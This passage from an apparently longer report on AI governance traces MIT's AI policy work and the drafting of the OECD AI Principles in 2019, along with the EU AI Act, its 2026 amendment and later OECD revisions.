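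Some AI is also not limited to one sector. In January 2019 the examples at MIT were mostly programs built for one job, such as reading mammograms. Today a single language model may draft police reports and summarise patients' notes. If it has a fault, several regulators may each find only part of it, or none may find it at all. The US Senate had a similar problem with its committees. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* explains that a few senators formed the group to complement the committees because the technology was so broad. Models that work across sectors have brought Edelman's prediction that all governance would deal with AI closer to being true, but they have also strengthened the case for a few rules that apply to the models themselves.

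The European Union's AI Act, completed in 2024, is a general law covering AI across the economy, but most of its duties depend on what a system is for. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, said that it focuses primarily on high-risk systems, including biometric identification, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025). The high-risk list also includes hiring, credit scoring and several kinds of police and court work. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and use suitably representative data, a duty directly relevant to Buolamwini's findings. The Act bans a few uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile. It excludes systems that are only for military or national security purposes, so it would not have helped the defence panel.

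The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept this structure. It came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The main exception to sorting by use is a set of duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which apply however customers use the model.

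In practice, the European law is a general framework applied to a list of sectors. It gives a minimum level of protection where no specialist regulator exists, but someone still has to work out how the "high risk" requirements apply to a bail score as opposed to a heart monitor. The United States has no such law. In March 2026 the White House released a framework calling for federal policy to override state AI laws, according to *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), Stanford Law School's notice about the report by Astrachan and colleagues.

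### What MIT did next

MIT's next project, the AI Policy Forum, began by clearly favouring rules by sector. The Schwarzman College of Computing launched it in October 2020, with task forces planned on mobility, finance, health care, climate change and food supply, according to The Tech's *Schwarzman College of Computing launches AI Policy Forum* (2020). Only the first three went ahead. Daniel Huttenlocher, the college's dean, said in the launch statement that the Forum was not trying to write "another set of principles" and would offer guidelines "specific to a field of use". MIT News' *MIT researchers*, the advance notice of the Forum's first symposium, went further and called any single national AI policy unlikely. None of the three task forces dealt with criminal justice or defence, two of the hardest subjects from the Congress.

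The AI Policy Forum held three events, on 6–7 May 2021, 19 May 2022 and 28 September 2022, and the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT AI Policy Forum* now describes it in the past tense. Over time, it returned to more general questions. Two of the four panels in May 2022 dealt with clinical data and driverless cars, but the other two discussed what makes a good AI law and how to audit AI systems at scale. According to the forum's programme, large "core" models, which many companies build on, were making audits harder. Speakers at the September summit discussed AI rules across national borders, as well as consumer finance and social media, according to OODA Loop.

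The Forum grew at least partly out of the Congress. Besides the 2021 invitation from MIT CSAIL, the evidence is that Edelman co-chaired the Forum's mobility task force, and that he, Daniel Weitzner, Regina Barzilay and the OECD's Andrew Wyckoff were all on the program for the first symposium. But the college convened the Forum, and neither the launch statement nor the "About" page mentions the Congress. IPRI's people seem to have brought their ideas to a larger project that the college regarded as its own.

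The Congress was apparently never repeated, though the organisers called it "first" and "inaugural", which suggests that they hoped to hold more. The MIT Internet Policy Research Initiative's page lists only the 2019 meeting. The pandemic doesn't explain why there was none in January 2020, since American universities did not close until March. The word "annual" in Edelman's MIT Technology Review biography probably reflects a plan that the organisers dropped, perhaps because the Forum replaced the Congress.

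MIT returned to the argument in 2023 with a series of policy briefs on American AI governance. The college and MIT's Washington office led the work, and Huttenlocher, Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston wrote the main brief, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, according to beSpacific, a legal research blog. The brief proposes that laws regulating an activity done without AI should also apply when AI is involved, and that the same agencies should normally enforce them. This is close to Edelman's suggestion that AI governance may just be governance. But the brief also calls for audits of AI systems and considers a new oversight body for general-purpose models, which no existing agency clearly covers.

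## The OECD expert group at MIT and the AI Principles

The OECD's experts came to Cambridge to write general principles for AI. Edelman questioned the usefulness of such principles in his closing remarks. The experts' text was to cover AI in every sector, and governments had been discussing it for more than a year.

### How the draft reached MIT

In November 2017 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where member governments deal with internet and data policy, considered drafting a Recommendation on AI. Twelve delegations supported the idea, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but they differed over how much it should cover. Britain and Canada suggested limiting the work to transparency, trustworthiness and ethics. The Netherlands also wanted to look at access to data. Japan said the result must not be a binding, regulatory text that would discourage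 people from developing AI.

The committee agreed in May 2018 to form the expert group that became AIGO. The group's chair, South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee, whose member governments would judge the group's work. The OECD's membership list for the group includes nominees from 20 OECD countries and from Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI each had someone in the group, as did trade unions and privacy campaigners. MIT had two members, Taylor Reynolds and Jonathan Frankle.

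AIGO first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. TUAC, the unions' advisory committee at the OECD, sent two people. It wanted a right to an explanation, audits of machine learning for bias, and money to help workers whose jobs changed. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* criticizes many policy proposals because they "start and end with education and training".

Two OECD officials presented an early outline to a network of parliamentarians on 10 October. As Perset and Nishigata (2018), in *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, described it, the outline had three parts:

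- general principles, such as transparency, explainability and accountability
- operational principles for designing, developing and running AI
- principles for government policy, such as access to data and international cooperation

The experts met in Paris again in November. By their third meeting, at MIT in January, they were considering a preamble and only two parts, one of general principles and one for policymakers, according to *国内外の動向及び国際的な議論の動向* (2019), a briefing on AI policy in Japan and abroad by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. No full draft from either date has turned up, so it is hard to tell what happened to the operational principles, which no longer had their own part. But the final text includes practical duties about record-keeping and risk management among its general principles, so the experts probably merged the two parts.

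### The week at MIT

AIGO's members presented their draft to the Congress and planned to release a final version in Dubai the next month, according to MIT CSAIL. There is no record of the wording of that draft or of what the audience thought of it.

The Japanese briefing identifies one speaker whom MIT News leaves out. Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo and a member of AIGO, spoke in the last part of the day, which covered international consensus and the governance of AI. He described the draft AI principles of a Japanese government council that he chaired. He emphasized the one on education, which would give people chances to learn about AI from early childhood to old age, so that the technology did not leave a new group behind. Japan opened the draft to public comment on the day of the Congress.

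Sudoh, Bertrand Pailhès and Elissa Strome, who all appear in the Lohr article that MIT CSAIL reproduces, were at MIT that week because they belonged to AIGO. None of them wanted to slow AI down. Strome, whose institute ran Canada's strategy, called machine learning "the next truly disruptive technology" and saw opportunities for it in energy, the environment, transport and health care. Japan was investing heavily, and Sudoh said the emphasis was on "start-ups, small companies and young people". Pailhès wanted to develop AI in a way that "differs from China or California". He and others thought the Chinese state used the technology for surveillance, while a few internet companies in California got rich by mining society for data.

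Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD said the organisation hoped to "get out in front and help create some sort of policy coherence". Such coherence is difficult when countries compete for the same researchers and start-ups, because a government that writes strict rules may fear losing them to a neighbour with looser ones. Common principles reduce that risk a little, but only if the neighbours also follow them.

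Hal Abelson taught the officials a half-day class on machine learning, beginning with a short history of the field since the 1950s and an explanation of how the technology works. The officials then trained and tested a neural network, using computer vision, and went through some case studies. "These machines do what they do because they are trained," Abelson told them. If all the pictures of dogs in a training set show them on grass, the network may fail to recognise a dog on a beach, and the person who chose the pictures is responsible for that. Abelson wanted the class to keep two questions in mind when thinking about regulation: "Who is being mistreated? Who is being left out?" Natalie Lao wrote a post about the class for IPRI, but no copy has been found.

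### From Dubai to the G20

AIGO held its fourth and last meeting in Dubai on 8 and 9 February, just before the World Government Summit there. Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, reported to his colleagues that the group had exhaustively reviewed the text and its structure and approved it in general terms. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *国内外の動向* (2019) describes the result as principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" together with a part on national policies and international cooperation. These are almost exactly the headings of the final Recommendation. The experts may have settled on them in Dubai, or the headings may already have been in the MIT draft and been left out of the very brief Japanese summary of it.

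OECD staff turned the experts' paper into a draft Recommendation, and the committee approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, eight months after AIGO first met. The OECD (2019) announced that 42 countries had signed up: its 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

According to the OECD's background note, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka in June welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD. Within six months of the MIT meeting, China had therefore supported, at least on paper, principles that Pailhès may have hoped would set Europe apart from China.

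### What governments agreed to

The Recommendation has five principles for "AI actors", meaning the people and organisations that build, deploy or run AI systems, and five recommendations for governments.

| | Heading | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Using AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality |
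| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respecting the law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for a human decision |
| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and letting those it harms challenge the result |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Making systems safe even under foreseeable misuse, keeping records and managing risks |
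| 1.5 | Accountability | Answering for whether a system works properly and respects the other principles |
| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Supporting research, and open datasets that are representative and protect privacy |
| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Providing infrastructure and safe ways to share data |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment | Allowing trials in controlled settings and reviewing existing rules |
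| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market change | Teaching skills and supporting workers whom AI displaces |
| 2.5 | International cooperation | Sharing knowledge and working on common standards |

A subgroup of AIGO, led by Juárez Mojica and the Slovenian researcher Marko Grobelnik, had to write a definition of AI that was technically sound, that non-specialists could understand, and that would still apply as the technology changed. The subgroup finished it in Dubai. *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (OECD, 2019) sets out the group's shared understanding of an AI system and describes the stages in a system's life.

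The longer version of the 2019 definition, in the OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), describes a system that perceives its environment through data, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to work out options. The system then produces a recommendation, prediction or decision that can influence the environment. In Regina Barzilay's mammogram tool, the data are the pixels of the scan, the model links patterns in those pixels to later cancers, and the output is an estimate of the patient's risk. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* allows either a machine or a person to act on the output, so the tool still counts as AI if a doctor decides what to do next.

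The Recommendation itself uses a shorter definition, without the three steps. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, including an older program that scores loan applications using hand-written rules. This breadth is useful because an applicant whom a computer has wrongly refused a loan needs an explanation whether or not the computer learned its rules from data.

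### How much of it came from MIT

Nearly everything that speakers at MIT worried about is in the Recommendation. But the same concerns were already in the OECD's discussions before January.

| Theme | Raised at MIT by | Place in the Recommendation | Earlier appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Baker, Torralba | 1.3 | OECD outline, October 2018 |
| Accountability | Weitzner | 1.5 | OECD outline, October 2018 |
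| Bias | Rose, Abelson | 1.2, 1.4, 2.1 | OECD slides, October 2018 |
| Access to data | Torralba, Barzilay, Price | 2.1, 2.2 | Dutch suggestion, November 2017 |
| Jobs | Brynjolfsson, Wyckoff | 2.4 | OECD slides, October 2018 |

Other groups were publishing similar lists at the time. In October 2018 the Public Voice, a coalition that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had set up, issued 12 guidelines that began with a right to transparency. The centre's director, Marc Rotenberg, was a member of AIGO, as were two officials from the European Commission. The Commission's expert group published a draft in December that included accountability, non-discrimination and data governance. AIGO's members could have found the main themes of the Congress in any of these lists.

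The recommendation on jobs looks more like the work of the unions than of Brynjolfsson, who had spoken at the Congress about redesigning jobs. Governments promised a "fair transition", with training, support for displaced workers and talks between employers and employees. TUAC had been asking for much the same, but the text did not include its demand for collective bargaining.

The recommendation on datasets is the best candidate for an MIT contribution. The OECD called for "curated and accurate data" in its October slides, but for open datasets that are "representative" in the final text. The word "representative" covers both Barzilay's request for testing across populations and Abelson's question about who is left out. It may have come from the week at MIT, but it may equally have come from the European draft, from a member who already knew about Joy Buolamwini's work, or from someone in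 Dubai.

IPRI hosted one of AIGO's four meetings, and the OECD thanked it for doing so. The experts discussed their draft there and showed it to the Congress. MIT could also make its case at any of the meetings through its two members. Nobody has recorded a sentence that changed because of something said on a panel or learned in Abelson's class. The class may have helped the officials understand what they were writing, but the text would not show it.

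### Whether a text without force can matter

Critics usually complain that principles like these are too vague to break and that nobody would enforce them. Much in the Recommendation supports this. Four of its five principles include a qualification about context and the "state of art". If the best available explanation of a deep network is as poor as Torralba described, a company could explain very little to its customers and still claim to comply. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *報告書２０１９（案）概要* (2019) noted that the Recommendation stopped at principles and general explanations, and that the committee would discuss concrete measures later.

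Some passages are more demanding. Under principle 1.3, a person harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. That would give a defendant with a high COMPAS score more than the Wisconsin court's ruling on the tool did. The United States endorsed the principle in 2019, but the defendant can't enforce it in court because the Recommendation creates no legal rights.

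The OECD's defenders can point, as Lohr did, to its 1980 privacy guidelines. These weren't binding either, but they urged countries to pass privacy laws and defined personal data broadly, as anything that could identify someone. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988, for example, refers to them in its preamble. A government that has decided to legislate needs definitions and a list of duties, and using ones its trading partners have already accepted saves time and argument. Companies that operate in several countries also prefer to have the same definition in each.

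This works only where a government wants to legislate. The United States also endorsed the 1980 guidelines, but forty years later it still had no general federal privacy law.

The AI text was weak partly because countries had to agree on it. Japan had ruled out anything binding from the start, and a stricter Recommendation would probably have attracted fewer than 42 countries or taken much longer than eight months.

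### The Principles since 2019

The OECD's definition of AI, which is not one of the principles, has had the clearest effect on law. By 2023 the original wording had become awkward, because a chatbot that writes a poem isn't obviously making a prediction, recommendation or decision, and its objectives may not have been spelled out. In November 2023 the OECD's Council revised the definition to add "content" to the possible outputs and to allow for implicit objectives. The Council also recognised that some systems keep changing after release.

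The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the revised definition, according to the OECD's five-year review for its ministers (OECD, 2024). In the EU, the definition helps determine which software the law covers, and a company has no duties under the Act for a product that falls outside the definition. European legislators wrote those duties themselves, but part of the Act's binding text comes from an OECD document that cannot be enforced.

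Evidence for the principles' own influence is weaker. The review found that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had built their national AI strategies partly on them, and that Britain and Israel had adopted principles that reflect them. It also counted 41 national strategies among the countries that had signed up, compared with only a few worldwide in 2017. But France and Canada already had theirs when their officials came to MIT. The OECD was also assessing its own work, partly from what governments told it. And almost any AI strategy will have something in common with principles this broad.

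Much of that information comes from the AI Policy Observatory, which Wyckoff mentioned at MIT as a way to produce realistic assessments of AI's effects, including on jobs. Perset and Nishigata had already announced a 2019 launch in their October slides. The OECD began surveying governments for it in 2020, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The OECD now says it covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The database is useful for finding out what governments have announced, but less useful for judging whether their policies work. According to the five-year review, countries rarely monitored and evaluated their own AI strategies.

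Governments updated the principles in May 2024, according to the OECD's overview. The review had proposed adding more about misinformation, deliberate misuse, and how to deal with systems that cause harm or behave in undesired ways. It had also proposed moving risk management and the tracing of decisions from the safety principle to the accountability principle, to make it clearer who has to do them.

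The number of adherents has grown slowly. By December 2023, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had joined the original 42, bringing the total to 46. An undated web page, *OECD AI Principles*, gives 47, and no later count was found.

The OECD has since turned to the practical measures that the 2019 text left out. In 2025 it was preparing a toolkit with region-specific guidance to help countries apply the principles, its digital policy chair said at the IGF's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI An OECD Toolkit* (2025). It has also merged with the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a 2018 proposal by France and Canada, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025).
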